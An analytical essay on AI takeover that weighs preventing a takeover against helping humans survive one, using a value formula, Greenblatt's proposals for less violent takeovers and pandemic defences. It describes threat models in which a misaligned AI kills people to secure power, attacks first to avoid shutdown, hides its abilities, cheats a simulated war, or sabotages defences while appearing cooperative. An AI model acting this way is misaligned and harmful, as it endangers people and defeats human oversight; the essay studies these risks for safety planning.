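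Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had the zoo in mind in 1970 when he said that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow takes this remark as his starting point. The zoo has almost no value on the present-people view because nearly everyone is dead. Matolcsi's 2 planets would not apply, since he requires that the remaining humans live in freedom. The main reason to prefer the zoo to extinction is the belief that humanity should continue in some form.

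A reader of *Levels of Doom* recalled a poll on whether it would count as doom if everyone now alive could live happily and die of old age, but no more babies were born. How bad this would be on the present-people view depends heavily on the words "near descendants". People who already have all the children they want might lose little, while a twenty-year-old who hoped for a family would lose a lot. Everyone would be dead in little more than a century, so this would count as extinction under Greenblatt's 300-year rule. Anyone who takes *s* from Greenblatt should therefore leave this case out of *v*.

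With uploads, the present-people score depends on whether a copy of someone's mind is that person. If it isn't, everyone has died and the score is 0. If it is, the score depends on what life on the server is like, which the people on it may not be able to find out. *Varieties of Doom* describes uploads in a terrarium run by a fictional AI called CelestAI, where whatever they meet may be CelestAI in disguise. A reply under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a stingy superintelligence could use even fewer resources by letting everyone die and restarting humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. On the present-people view this is extinction, but someone who cares only about humanity's long future might think almost nothing had been lost.

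The people reshaped to approve of the AI would say they were happy and mean it. Their approval is no evidence that the outcome is good, because the AI would have produced it whether or not the outcome was good. The same doubt applies in a weaker form to the free Earth. Bales notes that an AI could shape people's beliefs and preferences to influence civilisation indirectly, and those people might still think they were free. A reader who gives the free Earth a high score should be sure that its people really are free of this influence.

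### From the cases to one number

*v* is an average over the futures in which humanity survives, so the scores need weights. Take a reader with a present-people view who expects, given survival, a 75% chance of something like a free Earth, which this reader scores at 0.6. The reader gives the zoo 20% and scores it at 0, gives uploads 4% at 0.2, and puts the last 1% on people being reshaped or mistreated, at −1. Then

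*v* = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.448,

or about 0.45. Most of that comes from the free Earth. If the reader thought the zoo and the free Earth equally likely, at 47.5% each, *v* would drop to about 0.28.

A reader torn between moral views, as Matolcsi is, can average again. Giving half the weight to this valuation and half to a long-term view on which *v* is about 0 results in a *v* of 0.22. This treats the stakes as equally large on both views, since each sets extinction at 0 and human control at 1. Someone drawn to the long-term view may object that its stakes are far larger and should count for more, which would bring *v* closer to 0.

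The 1% chance of mistreatment matters little to this reader, but it could matter more than everything else to someone with a suffering-focused view. Scoring the mistreatment at −46 instead of −1 would bring *v* to about 0, even with a 75% chance of a free Earth.

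## Calculating the return on prevention and on mitigation

Suppose a donor can fund one more project, and must choose between making a takeover less likely and making people more likely to live through one. The choice depends on *v*, on how likely a takeover is, and on how many people would survive it. A short formula combines all three. The formula and its inputs are illustrative. None of the writers discussed so far proposes them, and readers who disagree with a number can substitute their own.

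### A formula for the value at stake

If there is no takeover, humans keep control and the future scores 1. If there is one, humanity either survives, which scores *v*, or dies out, which scores 0. The expected score is therefore

*V* = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × [*s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × 0] = (1 − *p*) + *psv*.

Changing one input slightly and holding the others fixed gives the return on each kind of work:

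- Lowering *p* is worth 1 − *sv* per unit. Preventing a takeover gains a future worth 1, but gives up one that was already worth *sv* on average.
- Raising *s* is worth *pv* per unit. It matters only if a takeover happens, and then it replaces extinction with a future worth *v*.
- Raising *v* is worth *ps* per unit, because better treatment helps only if a takeover happens and people survive it.

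The return on raising *s* does not depend on how high *s* already is. An extra percentage point of survival is worth the same whether one expects everyone to die or nearly everyone to live. Optimism about being spared still shifts the comparison toward mitigation, because prevention is worth less if a takeover would destroy less.

On a present-people view, *f* replaces *s*, because the survival of a small remnant does nothing for the billions who die. The value of *v* must then exclude the deaths, because *f* already includes them.

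### What ten points of survival are worth

The table compares four valuations, all with a 40% chance of takeover. The last column shows how large a cut in takeover risk would do as much good as a ten-point rise in survival.

| Valuation | Lowering *p* | Raising *s* or *f* | Raising *v* | Ten points of survival equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people (*v* = 0.8, *f* = 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 5.3 points of takeover risk |
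| Middling (*v* = 0.1, *s* = 0.75) | 0.925 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.43 points |
| Long-term (*v* = one billionth, *s* = 0.75) | Almost 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.3 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ points |
| Survival worse than death (*v* = −0.5, *s* = 0.75) | 1.375 | −0.2 | 0.3 | A loss, like adding 1.5 points |

On the present-people view, raising the expected share of people who survive a takeover from 50% to 60% does as much good as cutting takeover risk from 40% to about 35%. With 8 billion people alive and a 40% takeover risk, the higher survival share saves 320 million lives in expectation. Each is worth 0.8 of a life under human control, so the gain equals 256 million full lives. The cut in takeover risk saves 213 million full lives in expectation. It also keeps another 213 million people, who would have survived a takeover anyway, under human control. This raises the value of each of their lives from 0.8 to 1, which adds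 about 43 million full lives and brings the total to 256 million.

A *v* of 0.8 is generous. The reader in the previous section who put *v* at about 0.45, after allowing for zoos and uploads, would use *s* instead of *f*, and would treat a ten-point increase in the chance of survival as worth a 2.7-point reduction in takeover risk.

At a *v* of 0.1, survival has some value, but prevention is worth far more. Even guaranteeing that humanity survived every takeover, by raising *s* from 75% to 100%, would be worth only about as much as reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point. Doubling *v* from 0.1 to 0.2 would be worth about as much as a 3-point reduction. Someone with this valuation who works on mitigation should therefore care more about how well survivors would live than about making survival more likely.

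This is even more true on the long-term view, where more survival adds almost nothing. If survivors also received 1% of all reachable resources, and value grew in proportion to resources, *v* would rise by 0.01. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.003, or about 0.3 points of takeover risk. An AI willing to give up 1% of those resources would presumably not kill the recipients, so an agreement that covered every takeover would be worth slightly more, about 0.4 points. A ten-point increase in the chance of bare survival would be worth about a hundred million times less.

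When survival is worse than death, prevention is worth more than 1 per unit, because it avoids something worse than extinction. Raising *s* does harm, but raising *v* from −0.5 to 0 would be worth as much as cutting takeover risk by about 11 points. On this view, mitigation should try to stop survivors from being mistreated rather than increase their number.

### Whether the chance of extinction should change anyone's plans

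In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that "it probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. He reasons that survivors would be disempowered anyway and the future would probably be much less good, especially in how the AIs used the resources of space.

The formula supports his claim when *v* is small. If *v* is 0.1, lowering *p* is worth 0.91 per unit when extinction is 10% likely and 0.99 when it is 90% likely. No real decision about AI risk is precise enough for that difference to matter. If *v* is a billionth, the two values are practically identical.

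On the present-people view, the claim fails. If a takeover would kill 25% of people, *f* is 0.75 and lowering *p* is worth 0.4 per unit. If it would kill 90%, lowering *p* is worth 0.92 per unit, or 2.3 times as much. Raising survival by ten percentage points would be worth as much as lowering takeover risk by 8 points to the optimist, who expects the lower death toll, and 3.5 points to the pessimist. This difference might not change a choice between two projects when one is ten times as cost-effective as the other, but it would change how someone divided a large budget. It could also affect whether they worked on AI at all, because preventing a pandemic looks better by comparison if a takeover would leave most people alive and well.

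Greenblatt limits his claim to "typical worldviews", and among people who work on AI risk those probably give a lot of weight to the long-term future. But even they have one decision that depends heavily on *s*. The return on raising *v* is *ps*, which is 0.36 when extinction is 10% likely and 0.04 when it is 90% likely. A project to improve the treatment of survivors is therefore nine times as valuable to the optimist, however small *v* is. (This does not apply to a project that would also make the AI spare people, such as the agreement to share resources.)

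### How much a given effort buys

The returns so far are per point, but removing a point of takeover risk might cost a donor far more or far less than adding a point of survival. For mitigation to match prevention, the money that would remove one point of takeover risk would have to add (1 − *sv*)/(*pv*) points of survival instead. That is about 2 points on the present-people view, 23 on the middling one and 2.5 billion on the long-term one.

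Practical differences between projects could plausibly outweigh a factor of 23, but not a factor of 2.5 billion. One reason is that tractability (how much progress extra effort produces) usually varies between problems by no more than about a factor of 100, according to *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The argument assumes that each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. If a doubling solved 1% of a problem, solving a tenth of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If a doubling solved the whole problem, somebody would probably have solved it already. Most problems that look worth attempting fall between these extremes.

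If we again assume that each doubling of spending buys equally many points in either kind of work, the best way to divide a budget is in proportion to the two returns. On the present-people view, that means 65% for prevention and 35% for mitigation. On the middling view, it means 96% and 4%. On the present-people view, the optimist about deaths would give 44% of the budget to mitigation and the pessimist 26%, which shows how far Greenblatt's claim fails on that view.

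Current spending may be far from the ideal split, so the next dollar need not be divided in that ratio. If prevention receives $100 million and mitigation $1 million, another $1 million would double the mitigation budget but add only 1% to the prevention budget. Even with *v* at 0.1, that million would do about three times as much good in mitigation as in prevention, and mitigation would remain the better use of extra money until it reached around 4% of total spending. These results assume that doubling the budget gains the same number of points in either field, which nobody has measured.

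Forethought expects some work of this kind to stay extremely neglected, such as trying to ensure that a misaligned AI produces a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone. Hardly anyone cares about that, whereas most people do not want to die. The United States government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed them all.

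Toby Tremlett, who hosted the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that calculation. He points out that the $10 million figure was designed to help departments choose between much smaller investments, not to value avoiding extinction. He seems right about the trillion dollars, but people do want to stay alive, and that is as good a reason to pay for surviving a takeover as for preventing one. Work that keeps people alive could therefore attract wide support once the danger was obvious, while work on how resources are used in the far future probably would not.

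Prevention is short of money and people too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that takeover risk is getting more attention but remains much more neglected than it should be. Forethought guesses that work on improving futures in which humanity survives is, as a whole, 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on avoiding catastrophe but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. That work includes space law and the rights of digital minds, so the guess is only weak evidence about mitigation in particular.

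New fields also take years to become useful. Forethought thinks work in such fields looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, because otherwise the work might come too late to matter. The gains have to last as well. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen observed that extinction is permanent, while improvements to values and institutions could fade unless something locks them in. A takeover might well lock in an AI's attitude to humans, because an AI with no rivals could keep that attitude for a very long time. A small improvement made beforehand might therefore persist.

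### When a takeover looks almost certain

Under the formula, someone who expects a takeover has more reason to prepare for the aftermath, but no less reason to try to prevent one. At a *p* of 95% instead of 40%, an extra point of survival is worth more than twice as much, because people are more likely to need it. The return on lowering *p* is still 1 − *sv*, so going from 95% to 94% is worth exactly as much as going from 40% to 39%. Even at a *p* of 95%, with *v* at 0.1, lowering takeover risk by one point would be worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by ten.

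High risk therefore strongly favours mitigation only if it also makes each percentage point of risk harder to remove, which depends on why the risk is high. Some prevention projects cut the risk by a fixed proportion. A project that removed a tenth of it would lower *p* by 4 points if *p* were 40% and by 9.5 points if it were 95%, so high risk would raise the return on prevention just as it does for mitigation. Other projects raise the chance of success by a fixed proportion, for instance by fixing one of many separate things that all have to go right. Making success a tenth more likely would lower *p* by 6 points if the chance of success started at 60%, but by only half a point if it started at 5%.

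With *v* at 0.1 and *p* at 95%, that half-point would be worth about half as much as ten points of survival, and the 9.5 points would be worth about nine times as much as those ten points.

Greg Colbourn, who took part in Tremlett's symposium, expects disaster and still chooses prevention. He puts the chance that misaligned superintelligence destroys the biosphere this century at about 90% unless governments enforce a global ban on developing it. He donates to and campaigns for a group that promotes such a ban. Even a very high *p* can be reduced a lot if one policy would remove most of the danger. Someone who thought a ban was politically impossible and alignment research was hopeless would have much more reason to turn to mitigation.

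### Projects that change both, and mitigation that backfires

Some projects change both *p* and *s*, so their value is the sum of the two gains. On the present-people view, a project that cut takeover risk by 1 point and raised the chance of survival by 3 would be worth 0.006 + 0.0096, or about 0.016, mostly from survival. With *v* at 0.1, the same project would be worth about 0.010, nearly all of it from prevention.

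Making AIs averse to risk might help with both prevention and mitigation. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* explains that an AI may prefer a modest, certain offer to a gamble on taking over the world if it gains less and less from each extra unit of resources. If such an AI did take over, the last billionth of its resources would be worth very little to it, so even a faint wish to keep people alive might be enough for it to spare them.

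The formula also omits a benefit. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and that work that does nothing to prevent an eventual takeover might still reduce those deaths. Such work would then also slightly raise the value of futures in which humans keep control.

Mitigation could instead raise *p*, for example by drawing good researchers away from prevention. If it raises survival by Δ*s*, it is still worth doing as long as it raises takeover risk by less than

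Δ*p* = *pv*Δ*s* / (1 − *sv*).

The last column of the table gives this limit for a ten-point gain in survival. It is about 5 points on the present-people view and 0.4 with *v* at 0.1. (The exact limit for a change this large is a little higher, about 6 points on the present-people view, because a takeover is less bad when more people survive it.) A project that added ten points of survival and one point of takeover risk would be well worth it to someone who cared mainly about people alive now, but a mistake to someone who set *v* at 0.1. On the long-term view, almost any increase in takeover risk would be too much unless the project also secured humans a real share of resources.

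Work to improve how survivors live could justify at most *ps*Δ*v* / (1 − *sv*) of extra takeover risk. Doubling *v* from 0.1 to 0.2 would justify up to about 3 extra percentage points.

### What comes after a prevented takeover

The formula scores every future without a takeover at 1. Forethought gives a reason to doubt this score for the futures that prevention saves. In a hypothetical case, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and achieves 19% of the best feasible value if it avoids one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and achieves 1% if it avoids one. If someone's work has just averted a catastrophe, the world is 95% likely to be badly run. The expected value of the future they saved is then 1.9% of the best feasible value, compared with 10% for a simple average of the two worlds.

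If rescued futures scored 0.2 instead of 1, lowering *p* with *v* at 0.1 would be worth 0.2 − 0.075 = 0.125, and ten points of survival would equal about 3 points of takeover risk instead of 0.4. That is a large change, but the numbers are invented, and the futures saved could instead be better than average. If a given amount of computing can produce far more intelligence than people now think, AI would advance faster and takeover would be more likely, but every resource could also do more good. Forethought finds the pessimistic argument stronger but calls the matter debatable. The pessimistic argument also matters little on a present-people view, because most people would still have decent lives in a badly run world that wasted the galaxies.

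Someone who thinks the AIs' own civilisation would have value needs to add a term for it to the calculation. If what the AIs did with the universe scored 0.2 whatever happened to humans, preventing a takeover would be worth 0.8 on the long-term view instead of 1. Raising that 0.2 to 0.21 by improving how the AIs used resources would be worth as much as cutting takeover risk by half a percentage point, and more than winning humans a 1% share. Forethought suggests choosing the goals people try to give AIs so that a superintelligence which disempowered humanity would still produce a good future. Strictly speaking, this is neither prevention nor mitigation, because the future could be good without any humans in it.

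### Acting on more than one moral view

Few people are sure which valuation is right. Averaging *v* across the plausible ones, as a reader in the previous section did, assumes that the gap between extinction and human control is equally large on each. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists other ways to put moral views on a common scale. For example, one method assumes that the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same size on every view, and another assumes this of the gap between the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe. Philosophers have not settled which method is correct, or whether such comparisons are meaningful.

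The choice of which gap to treat as equal across views can matter more than the weight given to each view. A person might split their weight evenly between a present-people view with a *v* of 0.8 and a long-term view with a *v* of one billionth. If the gap between extinction and human control is the same size on both views, the combined *v* is about 0.4. If instead the gap between extinction and a spared Earth is the same size on both, and is set to 1, human control is worth 1.25 on the present-people view and a billion on the long-term one. The average is about 500 million, so the combined *v* is about two billionths. Cutting the weight on the long-term view to 1% would raise *v* only to about one ten-millionth.

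Letting the long-term view win on these grounds means accepting a *v* of one billionth, and so being indifferent between a spared Earth for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of human control with extinction otherwise. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed a similar gamble in Tremlett's symposium. The choice was between a flourishing civilisation confined to the Solar System and a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society across all the reachable stars, with extinction if the gamble failed. He called it "wild" to prefer the gamble, but he thought that views on which value levels off are also really problematic, and he had no position he was excited about.

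Assuming that value levels off may not lead to different decisions. Forethought points out that if the universe already contains enormous numbers of other beings, anything people on Earth do changes the total value only slightly. Over such a small change, a curve is almost a straight line, so a person who thinks value levels off might have to act much like someone who thinks it never does.

A view on which goodness has a limit but badness does not creates the opposite problem. If one happy planet is close to the limit, and misery keeps getting worse as it spreads across 10²² star systems, then by Forethought's reckoning even a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst future would outweigh all the good that humanity could do. That would make *v* negative, but it would also make human control worse in expectation than extinction, so the formula, which assumes the reverse, would no longer apply.

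Giving each view its own share of the budget avoids having to compare their stakes. Suppose the person split between the two views gives each of them half. The long-term half goes entirely to prevention. If the present-people half is divided as that view would divide the whole budget, with 65% for prevention and 35% for mitigation, then about 17% of the whole budget goes to mitigation. However, the person has to settle both allocations in advance. Otherwise, knowing that the long-term half will go to prevention, they could put most of the present-people half into mitigation. That would bring the whole budget to 65% prevention and 35% mitigation, as if the long-term view had no influence.

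## Reducing the number of people killed while an AI takes power

An AI might kill a great many people while taking power, even if it would be willing to spare humanity once it was secure. Greenblatt estimated that, if industrial expansion does not wipe humanity out, the takeover would kill about 25% of people in expectation and have a 5% chance of causing extinction. He thinks the share killed could be a majority or close to zero.

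Halving those deaths would raise *f* from about 50% to 58%. With a 40% chance of takeover, that would save roughly 250 million lives in expectation. On the present-people view with *v* at 0.8, it would do as much good as cutting takeover risk by about 4 percentage points. It would matter much less to someone who sets *v* at 0.1 and cares mainly about whether humanity survives. For them, even removing the entire 5% chance of extinction would do only as much good as cutting takeover risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

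### Why a faint motive would not hold an AI back

An AI that had already won would give up very little by sparing people, but sparing them during the struggle could make it lose. Suppose an AI values human survival at a billionth of everything it would gain by winning. It would still kill everyone if that raised its chance of winning from 90% to 90.0000001%. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt therefore thinks that a very small motive to spare people would do little to reduce these deaths, but that a large one could reduce them a lot, for example if sparing people were one of the AI's top priorities.

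Weaker AIs have more reason to kill. A vastly superior AI could be nearly certain of winning whether or not people died, while a weaker one might need to kill to have a good chance. Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, suggests that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. They might also be able to make sure humans were harmless only by killing them. An AI that had seized only part of the world might exterminate most people to keep what it held.

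Failed attempts to take power can also kill people. That danger grows with the number of rogue AIs, because it takes only one that would benefit from a pandemic to start one. If there were 20 rogue AIs, each with an independent 5% chance of benefiting from a pandemic, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would benefit.

Killing also has drawbacks for an AI. It may need human allies for a while, and they might desert it if it started a massacre.

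### Greenblatt's proposal for less violent takeovers

In *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict*, a short post from 2024, Greenblatt asked whether people could make a takeover less deadly without preventing it. He had in mind a conflict between existing governments and an AI faction, probably with some human members, that killed hundreds of millions of people or even billions. He listed three hopes:

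- The takeover is a bloodless coup instead of a bloody revolution.
- Negotiation, or something like it, makes fighting unnecessary.
- A less lethal way of taking over is easier for the AI than a more lethal one.

Greenblatt was most excited about negotiation, but he saw a serious problem with it. A surprise attack might be extremely useful to an AI, and starting talks would reveal that it was a threat. He suggested keeping the talks secret from the rest of the world, or committing in advance to yield a large share of control to AIs under agreed conditions. He called the second idea a proxy conflict, which the two sides might settle by, for example, a simulated war instead of a real one. Even making negotiation seem possible might help.

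He expected the benefit to be mainly near-term, except in the case of deals with AIs that gain less and less from extra resources. Less violence would not clearly matter on a long-term view, which he thought might explain why so few people had worked on it. He was "pretty unsure" which approaches were best or whether any were tractable. He thought the topic deserved more investigation but did not plan to spend much time on it himself.

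The first two hopes could easily make a takeover more likely. An army that cannot resist an AI will suffer few casualties, but only because it loses easily. If people promise to hand over control after a simulated defeat, an AI could gain power that it could never have taken by force, perhaps by cheating in the simulation. Accepting a higher risk of takeover in return for fewer deaths might be reasonable for someone who cares mainly about people alive now and expects a takeover anyway, but someone who sets *v* at 0.1 should accept almost no extra risk. The third hope has less of this problem, because people can make the deadliest routes to takeover harder without making the less deadly ones easier.

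### How sure an AI would have to be that humans were harmless

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected in the replies that an AI might care about humans and still find it too risky to let them live. If it gave human welfare 0.1% of the weight in its decisions, it would have to be 99.9% confident that humans did not threaten what it cared about more before it would spare them. People might find a flaw in its software, or build a new AI with chips it did not control. Even if the AI had carried out a bloodless coup, Byrnes did not see how humans could prove that they were not planning a counter-coup.

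Greenblatt agreed that people would have to solve this problem as well. He added that the share of resources an AI spends on human welfare need not match how much it cares about human welfare. An AI that cared mostly about the very long run could spend half its resources on human welfare for several months and lose little in the long run.

Another commenter asked what such an AI could be afraid of, since it would have a thousand times humanity's resources, would not lose a war, and could rewrite all its software from scratch. Byrnes answered that a superintelligence is not omniscient. Even if it had provably secure code, robot armies and a permanent team of AIs searching for weaknesses, humans could still think of something that team had missed, just as prisoners sometimes escape even though guards control almost everything they can use.

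The discussion then turned to whether the AI could simply watch everyone. Greenblatt estimated what an early AI could manage, taking as his example a hypothetical GPT-6 that had just seized power. He assumed that developers trained it on the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, using all their computers for six months. If running the model were five times as efficient as training it, the same computers could process 10¹⁶ tokens in the next six months. Six months of 30 days contain 259,200 minutes, so for 8 billion people the AI would have

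10¹⁶ / (8 × 10⁹ × 259,200) ≈ 5 tokens per person per minute.

That is about four words, too few to follow a conversation, let alone to notice that people were speaking in code. Watching only the most dangerous tenth of the population would allow about 50 tokens a minute each, which might be enough if the AI could tell who they were. The estimate is also proportional to the available computing power, so an AI with a hundred times as much could read 500 tokens a minute per person. The estimate therefore describes a danger in the early months, as Greenblatt intended. He also expected watching everyone to be very difficult logistically.

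Greenblatt found it plausible that killing a large share of humanity could raise an early AI's chance of success by more than 0.1%. The person he was replying to agreed, but pointed out that the AI might need loyal humans for physical tasks its robots could not do. They added that mass killing is not especially easy and that attempting it could provoke much more opposition.

That last point weakens Byrnes's objection. The AI's choice depends on whether killing people is safer than leaving them alive. An AI that was only 99% sure humans were harmless would still do better to spare them if trying to kill them carried a 2% chance of losing everything. An AI also tends to need human labour most when its surveillance is weakest, soon after a takeover. It would be most dangerous if it had enough robots to do without people but too little computing power to watch them.

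### Defences against pandemics

An engineered pandemic is an attractive weapon for an AI because it kills people and leaves computers intact. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, described an AI that gambled on devastating humanity with biological weapons, attacking the survivors again, and then rebuilding. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a rogue AI could threaten to release a pathogen if anyone tried to shut it down.

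Snyder-Beattie's answer is "deterrence by denial", which means making such weapons less appealing by making them work less well. He is most interested in simple equipment that works against any airborne germ:

- Elastomeric respirators are reusable rubber masks that filter out 99% of particles. They last 20 years in storage, and he says he could wear one for six months without changing the filters.
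- Propylene glycol, the chemical in theatrical fog machines, damages and dries out germs in the air. He says there is enough to treat nearly all the industrial floor space in the United States around the clock, as well as many homes.

These would allow time for vaccines and other sophisticated countermeasures. Snyder-Beattie thinks a philanthropist could protect Norway for about $50 million, or roughly $9 per person. At the same rate, protecting everyone in the world would cost about $70 billion. He also thinks biological weapons differ from nuclear weapons, which get through however much the defender spends.

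It is more doubtful whether any of this would stop a superintelligence. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs take control and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called this "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes" in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The scenario assumes that AI will soon be able to cure ageing, and he thinks people with technology that good could also equip their buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

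Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, accepted part of this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that reality would probably be messier than one clean strike, and that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular plan. But he expected the most powerful AIs to be misaligned and to be developing the defences. They could appear cooperative by funding many useful projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Abram Demski, another commenter, made the same point. Tom Davidson, who was more hopeful, suggested that a company could have human experts independently list the 50 most promising defences, and become suspicious if its AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that a company would agree the omission was damning, since people rarely agree on which projects are obviously the right ones.

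Kokotajlo also thought that defences might prevent a decisive first strike, but that stopping the takeover would also require defeating a huge army of robots and drones. This severely limits how much defences could do to prevent a takeover, but preventing the first strike might be enough to reduce deaths if an AI that could no longer kill everyone easily chose a less violent way to take over. The AI might instead fight a long war, which could also kill billions.

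The risk of sabotage is a reason to buy simple equipment early. An AI developed in 2029 cannot secretly weaken a respirator that has been in someone's cupboard since 2027. Buterin's more ambitious ideas are riskier. He prefers making people harder to harm over building top-down defences, which he wrote a powerful AI could easily subvert and turn to its own use. But he also imagined a wearable device that makes medicines and injects them into its owner. An AI that gained control of millions of these devices could kill their owners directly.

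Pandemic defence probably lowers *p* slightly, because it removes one route to power and weakens one threat. It should hardly make a takeover easier as long as AIs do not control the equipment. It would also help against humans who misuse AI. Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that the research institute RAND had set out nine strategies for reducing the danger from people and groups who might use AI to design and release a bioweapon.

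How much these defences help may depend on the speed of AI progress. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the biological danger is greatest after AI can speed up biological research but before a superintelligence controls everything. Slow progress would lengthen that period and allow more time to build up stockpiles, while fast progress would shorten it but make a takeover more likely. Pandemic defence therefore does the most good if progress is slow, when weak AIs and human attackers are the bigger worry.

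### Keeping AIs dependent on people

An AI that needs people to run power stations and repair chip factories cannot kill everyone without destroying itself. In his 2024 post, Greenblatt wrote that one of the few measures existing alignment work did not cover was making sure that an AI faction depended on humans in important ways.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that does not care about humans and bargains with them over resources. The AI will give them at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without their cooperation. If AI made the resources in human hands ten times as productive, people would need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. The AI could agree to that only while it would lose more than a tenth of its output without their help, and a strong bargainer would offer just enough to keep people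 working.

Once the AI can do everything itself, it gains nothing by leaving resources to humans. People could still deter it by threatening to impose costs, but the threat would weaken over time if those costs grew more slowly than the AI's output. The model compares living standards before and after AI, so it does not predict when people would die, but an AI that no longer needed people would have one less reason to keep them alive.

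Mohseni also finds that an AI's dependence on humans helps only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. If several groups can supply the same labour, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. Needing a million technicians would give an AI little reason to protect the other 8 billion people. Control over chips and data centres gives more leverage, but only to the people who have that control.

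An AI's dependence on people lowers *p* while it lasts, because an AI that cannot run the economy alone would ruin itself by seizing it too soon. It also limits the deaths if the AI does attack too soon, since the AI would have to spare at least some people. Maintaining this dependence would mean limiting robots and leaving essential machinery under human control, which competing companies and countries would be reluctant to do. The risk is that people also come to depend on the AI. If it ran the farms and hospitals, switching it off could kill millions, and many people might side with it, so it is safer if people can still manage without the AI.

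### Lowering the gain from a first strike

An AI that expects humans to shut it down has a reason to attack first, and if humans expect that attack, they have a reason to shut the AI down before it happens. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when attacking is better for the AI. In each period, the AI earns a reward *r* and faces a chance *q* of permanent shutdown. It values each period's reward at a fraction *γ* of the previous period's. If it cooperates, its expected total is *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *q*)). If it attacks, it loses *C* once and can never be shut down afterwards, so its total is *γr*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*.

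Saklakov assumes that attacks always succeed. The table instead shows, for *γ* = 0.99, how likely success must be for an attack to be worthwhile to the AI, if a failed attack leaves it with nothing and attacking has no other downside.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Highest cost at which a certain victory is worth it | Lowest chance of success at which a costless attack is worth it |
|---|---|---|
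| 10% | 89.8*r* | 9% |
| 1% | 48.7*r* | 51% |
| 0.1% | 8*r* | 92% |
| 0 | Never worth it | Never worth it |

An AI that thinks it will probably be shut down will attack even if it is very unlikely to succeed, while one that thinks it is fairly safe will attack only if it is almost sure to succeed. Promising not to shut AIs down could therefore prevent some attacks, but it would give up the main way of stopping a misaligned AI, and it would reduce violence partly by letting the AI gain power unopposed. Making attacks more likely to fail does not have this drawback. If security measures cut the chance of success from 60% to 40%, an AI facing a 1% chance of shutdown would no longer gain by attacking.

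Better security could also make a takeover deadlier, because an AI that attacked anyway would be in a weaker position and so have more reason to kill. This effect would have to be quite large to outweigh the benefit of making a takeover less likely. If better security lowered the chance of a takeover, *p*, from 40% to 35% but raised the expected death toll of a takeover from 50% to 55% of humanity, expected deaths would still fall from 20% to 19.25% of humanity.

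Humans could also make shutdown less bad for the AI, for instance by storing its software instead of deleting it. This would give the AI more reason to cooperate while humans keep control, but only if it believes they will do this. In Saklakov's model, no stable peace is possible if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover and both sides know it. The model leaves out each side's uncertainty about the other, which might prevent or cause a war.

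The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines that uncertainty in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. War destroys resources, so both sides can usually do better by making a deal. They fight when they disagree about who would win, or when neither can trust the other to keep its word. Both problems are likely to be severe with AIs, whose abilities are hard to measure and can grow suddenly. Goldstein adds that limits on war usually depend on similarities between the two sides. Countries may spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides could fail to agree on what to spare even if both want to avoid total war.

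Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities more carefully and capping their growth. Both would also lower *p*, and a cap would slow the shift in power that makes promises hard to keep. However, Mohseni shows that even an aligned AI may hide its abilities if it is capable and expects humans to halt it, so better tests will help only if they can detect this. Goldstein's proposals to give AIs physical territory or a role in democratic politics are much more dangerous. Territory might give an AI something to lose, but it would also give a misaligned AI a base, and votes could give it a legal route to power.

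Governments face a similar problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country close to overwhelming military superiority through AI might avoid provoking rivals to attack while they still could. It suggests that rivals may not need to be certain that the leader would not trample them, and that being more confident of it might be enough. Such reassurance could prevent a war that killed millions before any AI took over. It would also lower *p* if it left countries in less of a hurry to develop AI. But it would do little to reassure a misaligned AI, which has to worry about what humans would do to it.

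## Training AIs so that a failure of alignment would be less bad for humans

Respirators, bargaining power and better security would change an AI's situation, but developers also shape the AI itself. Training that fails to give it the intended goals might still give it attitudes that matter a great deal to the people living under its control.

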